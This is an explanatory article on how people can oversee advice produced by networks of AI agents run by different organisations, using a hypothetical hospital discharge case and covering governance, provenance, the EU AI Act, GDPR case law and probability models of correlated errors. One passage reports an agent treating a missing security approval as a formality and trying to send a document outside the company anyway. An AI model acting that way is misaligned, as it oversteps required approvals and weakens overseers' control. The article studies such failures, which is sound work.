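# Human oversight of recommendations produced by networks of AI agents

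## What a network of recommending agents is and where a person can oversee it

Human oversight of an AI recommendation means that a person checks what an automated system proposes, and can change or refuse it, before anyone acts on it. Pilots, doctors and caseworkers have long done some version of this, mostly with a single program. In a newer arrangement, several programs run by different organisations pass results to one another, and the person who has to decide sees the final result.

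An agent is software built on an AI model that plans, acts through tools, observes the result and repeats. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, defines agents by this loop and so excludes a language model that answers a single prompt or performs a step in a fixed workflow. It also notes that words like "plans" describe a pattern in the output and do not imply human-like understanding. Each agent has a principal, the person or organisation that it works for and that is accountable for it.

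Researchers were designing mixed groups of people and agents well before language models could take part in them. Jennings and colleagues (2014), in *Human-agent collectives*, described teams of people and software that form for a task, share control and disband, and whose members have different interests and resources. Their main example was the aftermath of a disaster, where aid organisations, volunteers and drones pool information of very uneven quality. Two weeks after the Fukushima accident, for example, residents had put up more than 500 Geiger counters of their own. Jennings and colleagues wanted an auditable trail from the sensor to the decision, but they recognised that a detailed trail is hard for a person to read and that human activity leaves gaps in it. Ramchurn, Huynh and colleagues (2016), in *A Disaster Response System based on Human-Agent Collectives*, built such a system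 and tracked information throughout it. Language models have since made it much easier for agents to join such groups, because an agent built on one can read another agent's free-text message and act on it even if nobody designed the two to work together.

### A constructed example: transfer on Thursday

In a hypothetical case, a hospital discharge coordinator opens the file of a patient recovering from a hip operation. The screen shows one line of advice, which is to transfer the patient to the rehabilitation clinic on Thursday. Three agents contributed to it. The hospital's risk agent estimated how likely the patient is to deteriorate after leaving the ward, the insurer's coverage agent determined which rehabilitation the policy pays for and where, and the clinic's capacity agent reported a free bed on Thursday. The risk agent then combined the other two results with its own and wrote the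 advice.

The screen leaves out two facts. The clinic's agent takes its staffing forecast from a supplier's agent, and nobody at the hospital has heard of that supplier. The risk agent and the coverage agent also start from the same risk score, which the regional health authority calculates for each patient from past records. If the score is too low for this patient, the risk agent will rate the transfer as safe, the coverage agent will approve a lighter form of care, and the coordinator will see two organisations that appear to agree. Errors that several agents tend to make on the same cases are called correlated errors, and they make agreement weaker evidence than the number of agents suggests.

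The hospital, the insurer, the clinic and the supplier are the principals. The other three principals' agents are counterparty agents to the hospital, because other organisations run them and the hospital cannot inspect their design or internal state. A handoff occurs when one agent passes a result to another, which then builds on it. This case has three handoffs: from the supplier's agent to the capacity agent, from the capacity agent to the risk agent, and from the coverage agent to the risk agent. The four agents form a recommendation network, a set of agents that pass results to one another and jointly produce advice that a person uses to make a decision.

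The coordinator is the overseer, responsible for accepting, changing or rejecting the recommendation. She is also the user, who needs the advice to get through the day's discharges. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) highlights this double role, which has become common because agents ask their users for approval while working. Other people in the hospital also have oversight duties, further from the patient. In the radiology example in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a radiologist overrides a single wrong output, a clinical safety officer looks for patterns across many cases, and a governance committee can restrict the tool to certain groups of patients.

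Networks like the one in the example are still rare. Reid and colleagues consulted some marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups, and found in mid-2026 that organisations have many agents but seldom connect them on purpose. Some of the closest cases have an agent on only one side. For example, the company Pactum runs agents that negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within set limits, but people still negotiate for the suppliers.

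### How a network differs from a single tool

The more familiar arrangement is a single decision-support tool, with one supplier, one model and one output. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) traces the development of these tools in medicine from hand-written if-then rules to models that combine images, notes and laboratory values. Many of the later tools still make one inference and stop. For example, a chest X-ray model predicts a diagnosis, and a clinician reads it. When the prediction is wrong, the hospital knows which company to call. It can run the model on its own old X-rays and count the errors, and a radiologist can look at the same image the model processed.

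Even a single agent can give a reviewer a sequence of steps to judge, any of which may have gone wrong. Dinc and Ardic imagine an agent with the task "optimize anticoagulation for this patient", which would retrieve guidelines, assess bleeding risk, check for drug interactions and recommend a monitoring programme. The hospital that deploys the agent can at least log the steps and test the whole sequence.

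In the discharge case it cannot. The hospital would have to call four principals, and it does not know that the fourth exists. Nobody can test the whole network alone, because each participant can put only its own agents into a test environment. Reid and colleagues call this problem the joint evaluation gap. The hospital could build stand-ins for the missing agents, but the result would depend on its guesses about how they work. The coordinator also has nothing like the X-ray to look at, because the staffing forecast never left the clinic.

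### Why the last word is not enough

The coordinator still decides, and nobody can transfer the patient without her. But by the time she looks, earlier handoffs have determined which options she sees and what evidence comes with them.

*Transparency as Answerability* (2026) uses three versions of a hiring process to show what happens to the options before a person chooses among them. In the first, people shortlist the candidates together. In the second, they still meet to select candidates, but they work from an AI-generated ranking. In the third and most automated version, there is no meeting, the ranking alone determines who gets an interview, and no person sees the rejected candidates. A hiring manager makes the final choice by the same procedure in all three versions, so somebody who inspected only that step could not tell them apart.

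*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) makes a related argument that research on oversight concentrates on whether the operator relies too much on the tool, when the system has already shaped the choice. Suppose the coverage agent started with two clinics and home nursing, then removed everything except one clinic because the insurer has no contract for the rest. The coordinator can refuse Thursday, and she may even think of home nursing herself, but the screen doesn't show that it was once on the list or why it was removed.

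*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) finds that people can make better decisions when an AI system narrows their options. The system ranks the possible actions and lets a person choose only from the set it offers. One parameter controls the size of that set, which ranges from every action at 1 to only the top-ranked action at 0, when little randomness is added. The finding is a good reason not to treat every shortlist as a loss of control. In that system, however, one designer sets the parameter and can adjust it based on results. In the discharge case, the number of options is a by-product of the insurer's contracts and the clinic's rota, and nobody adjusts it for the patient.

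The evidence also changes as agents pass it on. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that searches the web and passes on an answer. The agent's internal state may carry uncertainty about whether the sources conflict or whether the answer depends on one weak source, but the next component usually receives only the query, the search results, the answer and perhaps a confidence score. The capacity agent could similarly receive the supplier's forecast as "one bed, if the night shift fills" and pass it on as "one bed".

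A warning can also stay in the record but lose its effect. In the opening example of *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026), a reviewing agent flags that sharing a document outside the company requires a security review and that the approval is missing. The handoff note describes this as a formality, and the next agent tries to send the document. The paper distinguishes between preserving information in a handoff and preserving its role in directing what happens next, both of which are necessary. The record still mentions the missing approval, so a coordinator who searched for deleted facts would miss this failure.

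Longer notes help only partly. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested chains of agents that had to work out the rules of test worlds, with each agent leaving a note for the next. Most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one. Agents leave out observations whose importance none of them has yet recognised, so later agents cannot combine those observations with their own. When agents could write from the full record instead, still within 300 characters, the two strongest models recovered 70% and 82% of the loss in the worlds where it was largest.

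The obvious fix is to pass on the full record, and Reid and colleagues report that some tightly scoped customer-facing systems already give the receiving agent the whole original context. Between organisations, this conflicts with another sensible control from the same framework, which is to give an agent only the information it has authority to pass on. The insurer cannot send a patient's entire claims file to the hospital's agent just to avoid leaving something out.

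### Three governance settings

Who governs the agents determines how much of this any one party can fix. Reid and colleagues classify deployments by the minimum set of common rules that bind any two interacting agents.

| Setting | What one organisation can see | What it can change alone |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance: one organisation governs every agent in the network | All agents' instructions, permissions and logs, and the messages between them | All of these, including the format of handoffs and the power to stop any agent |
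| Federated governance: several organisations run their own agents under rules they have agreed | Its own agents, the messages they exchange with others, and whatever the agreement obliges others to disclose | Its own agents; the common rules need the other participants or the platform that sets them |
| Open environment: agents meet with no common governing body | Its own agents and their messages, possibly without knowing who the other principal is or whether the counterparty is an AI at all | The scope of its own agents, and whether they deal with a given counterparty |

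Even under singular governance, where overseers can access everything, they may not understand how a result was reached, because the reasoning may be scattered over many agents' logs and agents can produce more of it than people can read. Under federated governance, actions are also harder to undo. Once an agent has made a commitment to another organisation or sent it data, its principal cannot reverse the step alone and has to go through the counterparty, the contract or the courts. The same can be true between two departments of one company if each has its own authority. In an open environment, it is safest to assume that any counterparty may be hostile. An organisation can then restrict its agent to a narrow task, or adopt voluntary standards for identity and reputation and hope that enough others do too.

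A network can leave its setting without anyone at the organisation deciding that it should. Reid and colleagues warn that a company may believe it governs the whole system when a customer or supplier has started to use an agent at the other end. Something similar has happened in the discharge case. Suppose that the hospital, the insurer and the clinic have signed a regional agreement, which makes their arrangement federated, but the supplier has a contract only with the clinic. The hospital cannot ask for the logs of the supplier's agent or object when the supplier replaces the model, so for the hospital this link is hardly better than one in an open environment. The case would be simpler if the supplier only hosted the model for the clinic's own agent, because Reid and colleagues count a vendor and its customer as jointly deploying one agent.

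### Admission, provenance and output review

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues against treating "human in the loop" as something a system either has or lacks. A person may set the goal, approve the plan, watch the work, interrupt it, inspect the result or investigate afterwards. In a recommendation network, people can oversee which agents are admitted, trace where recommendations come from and review the output.

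Admission is the decision whether an agent may take part in the network, and with what authority. In the discharge case, the hospital's technical and legal staff had admitted the insurer's and the clinic's agents months before Thursday, as sources of results with no power to book transport. The clinic admitted the supplier's agent without the hospital's involvement. Admission can keep out an agent that has no identifiable principal or asks for more authority than it needs, but it cannot establish that a properly admitted agent is right about a particular patient. The coordinator normally has no say in admission decisions.

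Provenance is the record of which agents, data and steps produced a recommendation. Jennings and colleagues broke it down into what the information derives from, who is responsible for it and how they derived it. Attribution, which means establishing which agent and which principal caused an outcome, relies mainly on this record. The coordinator can trace "Thursday" back to the messages from the insurer and the clinic, but no further unless those organisations supply their own parts of the record. The supplier is visible only if the clinic's part names it, and the common risk score only if both agents' records list their data sources and somebody compares the lists. Signing each part would give only limited assurance because, as Reid and colleagues note, a signature commits the signer to the record's accuracy but does not prove that the recorded action took place.

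Output review is the overseer's examination of the final recommendation before acting on it. On Tuesday afternoon the coordinator does this at her screen. Unlike any agent in the network, she can walk to the ward, talk to the nurse, ring the clinic and ask whether the bed really exists. But she cannot discover the discarded options, the supplier or the common score from the line of advice alone. She also needs time and the power to refuse. If an agent has already given away the patient's hospital bed when the advice appears, she is only being notified and no longer controls the outcome. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* draws this distinction between notification and control for any irreversible step. She also has to resist automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough independent checking. Under the EU's AI Act, overseers are expected to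 stay alert to this bias. It is hardest to resist when the advice is usually right and twenty other discharges are waiting.

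## What law and philosophy require of a human overseer

The discharge coordinator can refuse Thursday's transfer. Philosophers and lawyers have asked what more a person in her position needs before anyone can fairly say she was in control and blame her if the transfer goes badly. Their answers overlap a good deal, but most of these writers had a single system or organisation in mind, so it isn't obvious how well the answers apply to a case with four principals.

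### Tracking and tracing

The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep such control over the use of force, but had no detailed account of what it meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offered one, based on a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In their theory, a person is responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. An agoraphobic who cannot go outside to help someone fails the first condition, and a brainwashed person fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count an automated system as part of the process through which people act, and they turn responsiveness into a "tracking" condition and ownership into a "tracing" condition.

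Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts. The test is whether the output would change in the right way if the facts were different. For example, an image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies and got the answers right, but it did so by looking for snow in the background, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

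"Transfer on Thursday" could be right by the same kind of luck. Suppose the capacity agent dropped the supplier's warning that the bed depends on the night shift. The advice would be the same whether or not the shift fills. Or suppose the patient has become frailer since the regional authority last updated her records. Her risk score would not change, and neither would the two results based on it. The hospital can test its own agent for this kind of failure by changing one fact in an old case and running it again, but the joint evaluation gap prevents it from testing the whole chain this way.

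The condition also doesn't specify whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control while responding to the reasons of its designers or of lawmakers rather than those of its user, and that people can keep full control of a system and use it for bad ends. In the discharge case, the coverage agent may respond very well to the insurer's reasons for preferring one clinic. Before anyone can judge whether the recommendation tracks the relevant reasons, the principals have to decide whether the patient's recovery or the insurer's contract comes first when they conflict.

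In this theory, tracing differs from provenance because it leads to a person's understanding rather than to a data record. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be able to understand its capabilities and possible effects, and must also recognize that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. That person need not be the one operating the system. A drunk driver may be unable to steer at the moment of the crash, but we still trace responsibility back to the decision to drink.

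Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to a pilot whose plane has an automatic collision-avoidance system. Before flying, the pilot should check that the system will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency, or have someone inspect it for him. If he could have checked and didn't, he may be responsible for a crash he could no longer prevent. But he has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them failed in their duty, that person may be responsible. Designers are therefore obliged not to make the pilot's enquiries unduly difficult.

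They also describe how the condition can fail even when someone holds each piece of knowledge. Programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will judge when to use it. Commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon, so nobody has both the understanding and the sense of responsibility. The same gap could easily arise at the hospital if the technical staff know where the risk agent performs badly but the coordinator, who knows she will have to answer for the transfer, does not.

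In a network, each of the four agents might have somebody at its own principal who meets the tracing condition for it, yet there could be nobody who meets it for the recommendation, because nobody understands what happens when the four results are combined. For example, only someone who looks at both agents that use the shared risk score can see why the sharing matters.

### Four conditions for the person at the screen

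In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They define an overseer as effective if and only if she has causal power (she can make a relevant difference), epistemic access (she knows enough about her decision situation), self-control (she can choose a course of action and follow it through) and fitting intentions (she wants to do the job properly). On their account, the first three together amount to moral responsibility.

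Causal power requires options that work in practice. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace where people ignore the overseer's input by default. They distinguish these from options that are real but unattractive. If the hospital still has the patient's bed, refusing Thursday is a real option for the coordinator, even though it will annoy the insurer and delay another admission. Working conditions can also weaken an option. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had the authority to change the category, but they were overloaded and poorly trained, and some local managers discouraged or even banned changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

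The coordinator seems weakest on epistemic access, but that condition doesn't demand perfect knowledge. She needs to know enough to recognise a risk and find an action that would avert it. Arguably, she doesn't need to know that the supplier exists if she rings the clinic and asks a nurse whether the bed will be staffed on Thursday night. The nurse's answer would reach her without passing through any of the four agents. But she has twenty discharges to get through and can't tell from the screen which one she should call about. A useful provenance record would give her a reason to call, even if it was incomplete.

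An overseer can fail Sterz and colleagues' condition of self-control because she is exhausted, or because the work is so dull that a normal person's attention would drift. The condition of fitting intentions is trickier because the coordinator has a double role. In their example, an HR manager has to prevent unfair treatment of applicants and also invite only the best candidates to interview. These goals conflict when the only way to correct an unfair ranking is to invite people who look weaker on paper. The coordinator similarly wants both safe transfers and empty beds. Making her account for her decisions might make her more attentive, but if the hospital demands a written report only when she overrides the advice, she has a reason to accept it.

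Sterz and colleagues leave words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" vague on purpose, because overseeing a factory robot and overseeing an admissions tool require different levels of knowledge and power. As a result, two people can apply the same four conditions to the coordinator and disagree about whether she meets them. Still, the list makes it hard to answer a complaint that she lacks information by pointing out that she has an override button.

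### Many hands and one signature

If control is spread across four organisations, so is responsibility. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands. He argued that when many officials contribute to a decision, we distort responsibility if we place all of it on the person at the top of the hierarchy or assign it to the group as a whole. He preferred to ask whether each person helped cause the outcome and acted willingly, and to examine their excuses one at a time.

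Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, showed that investigators can trace failures to individuals more often than one might expect if they describe the failure narrowly enough. Nobody in particular caused "the environmental harm from a massive oil spill", but someone did skip the usual safety precautions when drilling the well. Similarly, no single person caused the unsafe transfer in the discharge case, but someone is probably responsible for the clinic's handoff format having no field for conditions, and someone for the hospital never asking the insurer which risk score it uses. Ignorance is also a weaker excuse than it first appears, because a competent official should expect common patterns of fault even without foreseeing the particular mistake. Dropped caveats and shared data sources are common enough that an official should expect them.

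Even so, Thompson conceded that the harm is often greater than individuals can be blamed for. He proposed making named people responsible in advance for monitoring an organisation's structure and for changing it or recommending changes. He calls them overseers, though they oversee the organisation rather than single recommendations. If they neglect this duty, they can clearly be blamed, even when many people contributed to the next failure. He criticised the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for declining to assess individuals, because reformers then could not tell which posts to redesign.

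Thompson wrote about governments, which can create new offices, but the hospital cannot create an office with authority over the insurer. Under the regional agreement, the three signatories could appoint someone to look after the network's structure, with a right to ask each of them about data sources and subcontractors. This arrangement would still not cover the supplier. In *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, Yang, Liu and Liu (2026) propose the more modest step of mapping the chain of accountability across developers, integrators, deployers and clinicians. They present this mapping as a way to organise analysis, and say that it has not yet been validated.

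Without such arrangements, blame tends to fall on the human at the end of the chain. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the reputation of the technical system at the expense of the nearest human operator. *TechDispatch #2/2025*, a paper on human oversight from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, takes up her idea and recounts the case of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been watching a television show on her phone. US investigators found that her distraction kept her from acting in time, and that Uber's system did too little to make sure she was paying attention.

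The coordinator could easily become a crumple zone. Her name is on the transfer form, and the log will record that she clicked "accept", while none of the people who shaped the other results signed anything about this patient. But she could still deserve blame in some cases. If a nurse had told her that morning that the patient was getting worse, she would have had both the knowledge and the power to stop the transfer.

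Overseers seem to notice when they lack a meaningful choice. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than those with one. Such feelings don't prove who is responsible, but an organisation that wants its overseers to take responsibility has some reason to make their choices meaningful.

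### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes several of these conditions legal duties, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. It assigns most of these duties to providers and deployers. Providers develop a system, or have it developed, and put it on the market or into service under their own name. Deployers use a system under their authority.

| Provision | Main duty | What the duty leaves open in the discharge case |
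|---|---|---|
| Article 12: logs | Providers must build high-risk systems that automatically record events relevant to spotting risks and monitoring operation | Each agent may have a log, but nobody has to join the logs together |
| Article 14: oversight | Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, interpret, override and stop them | The coordinator can stop the hospital's agent, but not the agents that feed it |
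| Article 25: supply chain | Providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs | An insurer that sends a result for its own purposes may not count as a supplier |
| Article 26: deployers | Deployers must give oversight to people with competence, training, authority and support | The hospital can train the coordinator only on what it knows about the network |

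These duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems, but the EU postponed it in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", *The National Law Review*, July 2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as deciding who is eligible for essential public services, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety certification, including many medical devices.

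The four agents may therefore fall under different rules at different times. If the hospital's risk agent counts as a medical device that needs outside certification, the rules apply to it from August 2028. If the insurer acts for a public authority and its agent decides who is entitled to care, the earlier date applies. The clinic's capacity agent and the supplier's forecasting agent count beds and shifts, so they probably aren't high-risk, but their errors can make the advice just as wrong.

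Sterz and colleagues found that Article 14 matches their own conditions fairly well. The power to override or stop a system corresponds to causal power, and the requirement to understand the system's limits corresponds to epistemic access. They also found the list in Article 14(4) uneven. It includes both a specific item, a stop button, and a broad one, understanding a system's capacities. It also mentions only automation bias among the many biases and states of mind that affect reviewers.

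Their sharpest criticism is that Article 14(4) mentions a system's output but never its input. This may matter little for a chest X-ray model, but in a recommendation network one agent's input is another agent's output, so an overseer must be able to examine inputs to examine the network. Article 26 partly fills the gap by requiring deployers to ensure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. But this applies only to the extent that they control the input data, and the hospital doesn't control what the insurer and the clinic send. Similarly, deployers must keep logs for at least six months, but only logs under their control.

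### Who is the provider of a network?

If the hospital combines the results and puts the combination into service under its own name, a generous reading of the Act could treat the network as a single high-risk system, with the hospital as its provider and the other agents as components. Article 25 would then require written agreements with the insurer and the clinic, which the hospital could use to demand information about data sources and subcontractors.

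The narrower reading, under which the Act covers each agent in the network separately, seems at least as natural. The insurer runs its agent to decide its own coverage and the clinic runs its agent to manage its own beds, so neither supplies the hospital with a component, any more than a colleague does by answering a question by email. The chain of written agreements also stops at the first agent that isn't high-risk. Even if the clinic owes the hospital information, Article 25 does not make the clinic obtain the same information from its own supplier when the capacity agent is itself outside the high-risk rules. The duties do not yet apply, so no court has had to choose between the two readings.

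Under Article 25, an organisation becomes the provider if it puts its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then cooperate and hand over the necessary information. These rules suit a system that passes from one organisation to another, but in the discharge case only the agents' results pass between organisations, not the agents themselves.

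### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people, including patients, the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent, with stricter conditions for sensitive data such as health records. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

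On a literal reading, an organisation could avoid the rule by placing a person at the end of the process. The EU's Court of Justice closed much of this loophole in December 2023 in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German company that calculates scores predicting whether people will repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA to explain her score. The company outlined its scoring method but withheld the details as a trade secret, and it argued that its clients made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led lenders to refuse a loan.

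The Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is an automated decision if the third party that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. The court was concerned that counting only the lender's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection. The applicant would have to seek an explanation from a lender that doesn't know how the score works, while the company that does know would owe her nothing under the rules on automated decisions.

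This is the most useful idea in present law for recommendation networks because it covers the earlier outputs that shape a decision as well as the final approval. In the discharge case, the regional health authority's risk score is the clearest candidate for this treatment. If a low score nearly always leads to early transfer and lighter care, the authority may be making automated decisions about patients while the coordinator believes she is making them herself.

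The judgment is hard to apply here, though. The Court considered one score, one recipient and a clear pattern of refusals. Here the score passes through two agents before a person sees anything, and the coordinator cannot "draw strongly" on a number she never sees. If the score, the coverage result and the capacity result each carry moderate weight, together they may also determine the outcome almost completely, even though nobody draws strongly on any one of them. A court could extend the reasoning in SCHUFA to that situation, since the same gap in protection would otherwise arise, but the judgment doesn't settle the question.

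In February 2025, in C-203/22, the Court clarified what explanation people can demand of an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet that requirement. It might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result, which is close to the counterfactual test that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use for tracking. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the competing interests.

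A patient could use these rulings to learn more about the regional score than the coordinator does. But she would first need to know that the score exists, and her right to an explanation covers only the processing of her own data. The supplier's staffing forecast, the link the hospital knows least about, contains nothing about her, so it probably falls outside that right as well as the AI Act's high-risk duties.

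The UK has moved from a bare ban on "solely" automated decisions towards an explicit test of what the person does. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling, meaning automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The government can specify in regulations what counts as meaningful. The Act also relaxes the general restriction on automated decisions, provided organisations have safeguards, but keeps tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. So in England, much of a patient's legal protection would depend on whether the coordinator's involvement is meaningful. UK courts may take account of SCHUFA but do not have to follow it.

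### How official guidance separates real from nominal oversight

The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, had described such a test before the new Act. Its *Guidance on AI and data protection*, last revised in 2023, says that a reviewer's role must be active and more than a token gesture. Reviewers need the authority and competence to go against a recommendation. They should also weigh the recommendation, consider all the available input data and take other factors into account. The coordinator could meet the requirement for authority, but she could not consider all the input data unless "available" means only what is on her screen. Under that reading, an organisation could meet the standard by showing her less.

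The EDPS paper, which goes further into working conditions, defines oversight as meaningful if it actively improves decisions and is more than a procedural formality, and as effective if it has a tangible good effect on outcomes. Sterz and colleagues treat the two words as synonyms, but the distinction is useful when someone reviews conscientiously and still misses the errors. The EDPS paper is not binding and offers no legal interpretation. Its most practical suggestion is that where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were deciding alone and set safeguards accordingly.

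To judge whether reviewers rely heavily on advice, auditors can look at how often they agree with it. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police followed its assessment in 95% of cases. That number is ambiguous by itself, since officers ought to agree with a tool that is right 95% of the time. Airports use a better check, in which software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. A hospital could similarly plant an occasional unsafe transfer among the coordinator's cases and block anyone from acting on it. The hospital would not need the insurer's or the clinic's permission, so this is one of the few tests of the network's last step that a single principal can run alone.

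The EDPS also recommends the four-eyes principle, in which a second person reviews a critical decision, either after the first or independently at the same time. Independent review reduces the first person's influence on the second. But if both coordinators read the same line of advice, both miss what it leaves out, so their agreement adds little. The second reviewer would add more by starting from the ward notes.

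Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority has published a voluntary framework specifically for agents. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) asks organisations to limit in advance what an agent can do, to define checkpoints at which a person must approve an action, particularly an irreversible one, and to keep checking that the approvals still work as oversight. It also asks them to allocate responsibility among the parties that develop, supply and use agents. Of the official texts considered here, it fits the discharge case best in spirit, because a checkpoint before anyone gives away the patient's hospital bed would preserve the coordinator's causal power. However, the framework is still addressed to individual organisations, and an organisation can allocate responsibility to outsiders only if it has a contract with them or some other leverage over them.

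### Green's objection to relying on reviewers

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks that much of this effort starts in the wrong place. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some of them restrict decisions without any human involvement, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some demand that oversight be meaningful. He argued that they share an empirical assumption, namely that people can oversee algorithms in the ways the policies ask, and that the research mostly contradicts it. (How well reviewers perform in experiments is a large subject of its own.)

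Green makes a separate and more troubling claim that failed human oversight does harm, because the promise of oversight makes it acceptable to deploy algorithms that governments should have rejected. Officials can answer worries about errors or bias by pointing to the person overseeing the algorithm, and vendors and agencies can blame the same person when something goes wrong. Elish's crumple zone then shields both the system and the decision to buy it from blame.

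IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments. According to the EDPS, its makers relied on oncologists to catch its errors, but many oncologists lacked the time, tools or understanding of the system to challenge it with confidence.

Before deployment, Green would require an agency to justify using any algorithm for the decision in question and to produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review these justifications, and the agency could go ahead only after democratic approval. The EDPS similarly wants institutional review, such as public evaluation and approval before deployment, to complement human oversight. It would ban systems that violate fundamental rights instead of asking reviewers to fix them.

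Much of this suits recommendation networks. An institution can ask the regional authority and the insurer which data they use, and it can refuse to admit an agent whose principal won't answer. The coordinator can do neither during a shift. Green's demand for evidence is also useful because a hospital that intends to list "human approval" among its safeguards would have to show that coordinators with this screen and workload actually stop unsafe transfers.

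But institutional review can't do the whole job. Green wrote about public agencies, which answer to voters, and it's unclear who would give democratic approval to a private clinic's arrangement with its supplier. Review before deployment also covers the network only as it is at the time. The supplier can replace its model a month later without telling the clinic, so approval would have to lapse or come up for renewal whenever an agent changes, and someone would have to notice the change.

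Sterz and colleagues take Green's evidence seriously, but they warn against discarding individual oversight before anyone has said clearly what would make it effective. They cite studies in which operators did catch a system's errors. Individual oversight also has a purpose apart from improving average performance, because an institution approves a way of treating thousands of patients, and even a good approval process will let through some cases that the system gets wrong. The GDPR's right to human intervention presupposes someone who can review such a case. The coordinator can learn from the ward nurse that a patient was confused last night and cannot manage the stairs at home, which no committee could have known when it approved the agents.

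## What formal models say a final reviewer can know

Weighing the nurse's report against the network's advice is a problem of probability, and mathematicians, economists and engineers have studied versions of it since the eighteenth century. Their models are far simpler than a hospital, and the accuracy figures used here are hypothetical. But the models still show what the coordinator would have to know about the network to judge how far to trust it.

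### When three agents agree

Suppose the hospital's, the insurer's and the clinic's agents each answer yes or no to whether the patient is fit to move on Thursday. Half of all such patients are fit. Each agent correctly judges 80% of the fit patients and 80% of the unfit ones. For this patient, all three answer yes.

If the agents' errors are independent, all three approve a fit patient with probability 0.8³, or 0.512, and an unfit one with probability 0.2³, or 0.008. Unanimous approval is therefore right 98.5% of the time (0.512/0.520). If all three agents copy the regional risk score, their unanimous approval is no more reliable than one agent's, which is right 80% of the time.

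The coordinator probably doesn't know whether her agents are independent or copy one source. If she gives each possibility an even chance, a unanimous recommendation is about 86% likely to be correct, which is lower than the 89% midpoint between the two cases. The reason is that agents that copy one source always agree, while independent agents with this accuracy agree on only 52% of patients, so unanimity raises the probability of copying from 50% to 66%.

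The pattern of copying also matters. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mentions a classic model with an "opinion leader" whom each other voter copies with some probability. If the insurer's and the clinic's agents each copy the hospital's agent half the time, independently of one another, unanimous approval is right 90% of the time.

Some patterns of error make unanimous approval even less reliable than copying does. Suppose the three agents wrongly reject fit patients for unrelated reasons, and no two reject the same one. But they all wrongly approve the same unfit patients, because their regional score is too low. Each agent is still right 80% of the time. Only 40% of fit patients now get all three approvals, because each agent rejects a different 20%, while 20% of unfit patients get all three. Unanimous approval is then right two times out of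 three, which is less often than a single agent's approval.

All these figures would be higher in a hospital where most patients are fit to move, but the gap between independent agents and copies would remain. If nine patients in ten are fit, unanimous approval is wrong in about one case in 577 with independent agents and one in 37 with copies.

### The jury theorem and the effective number of sources

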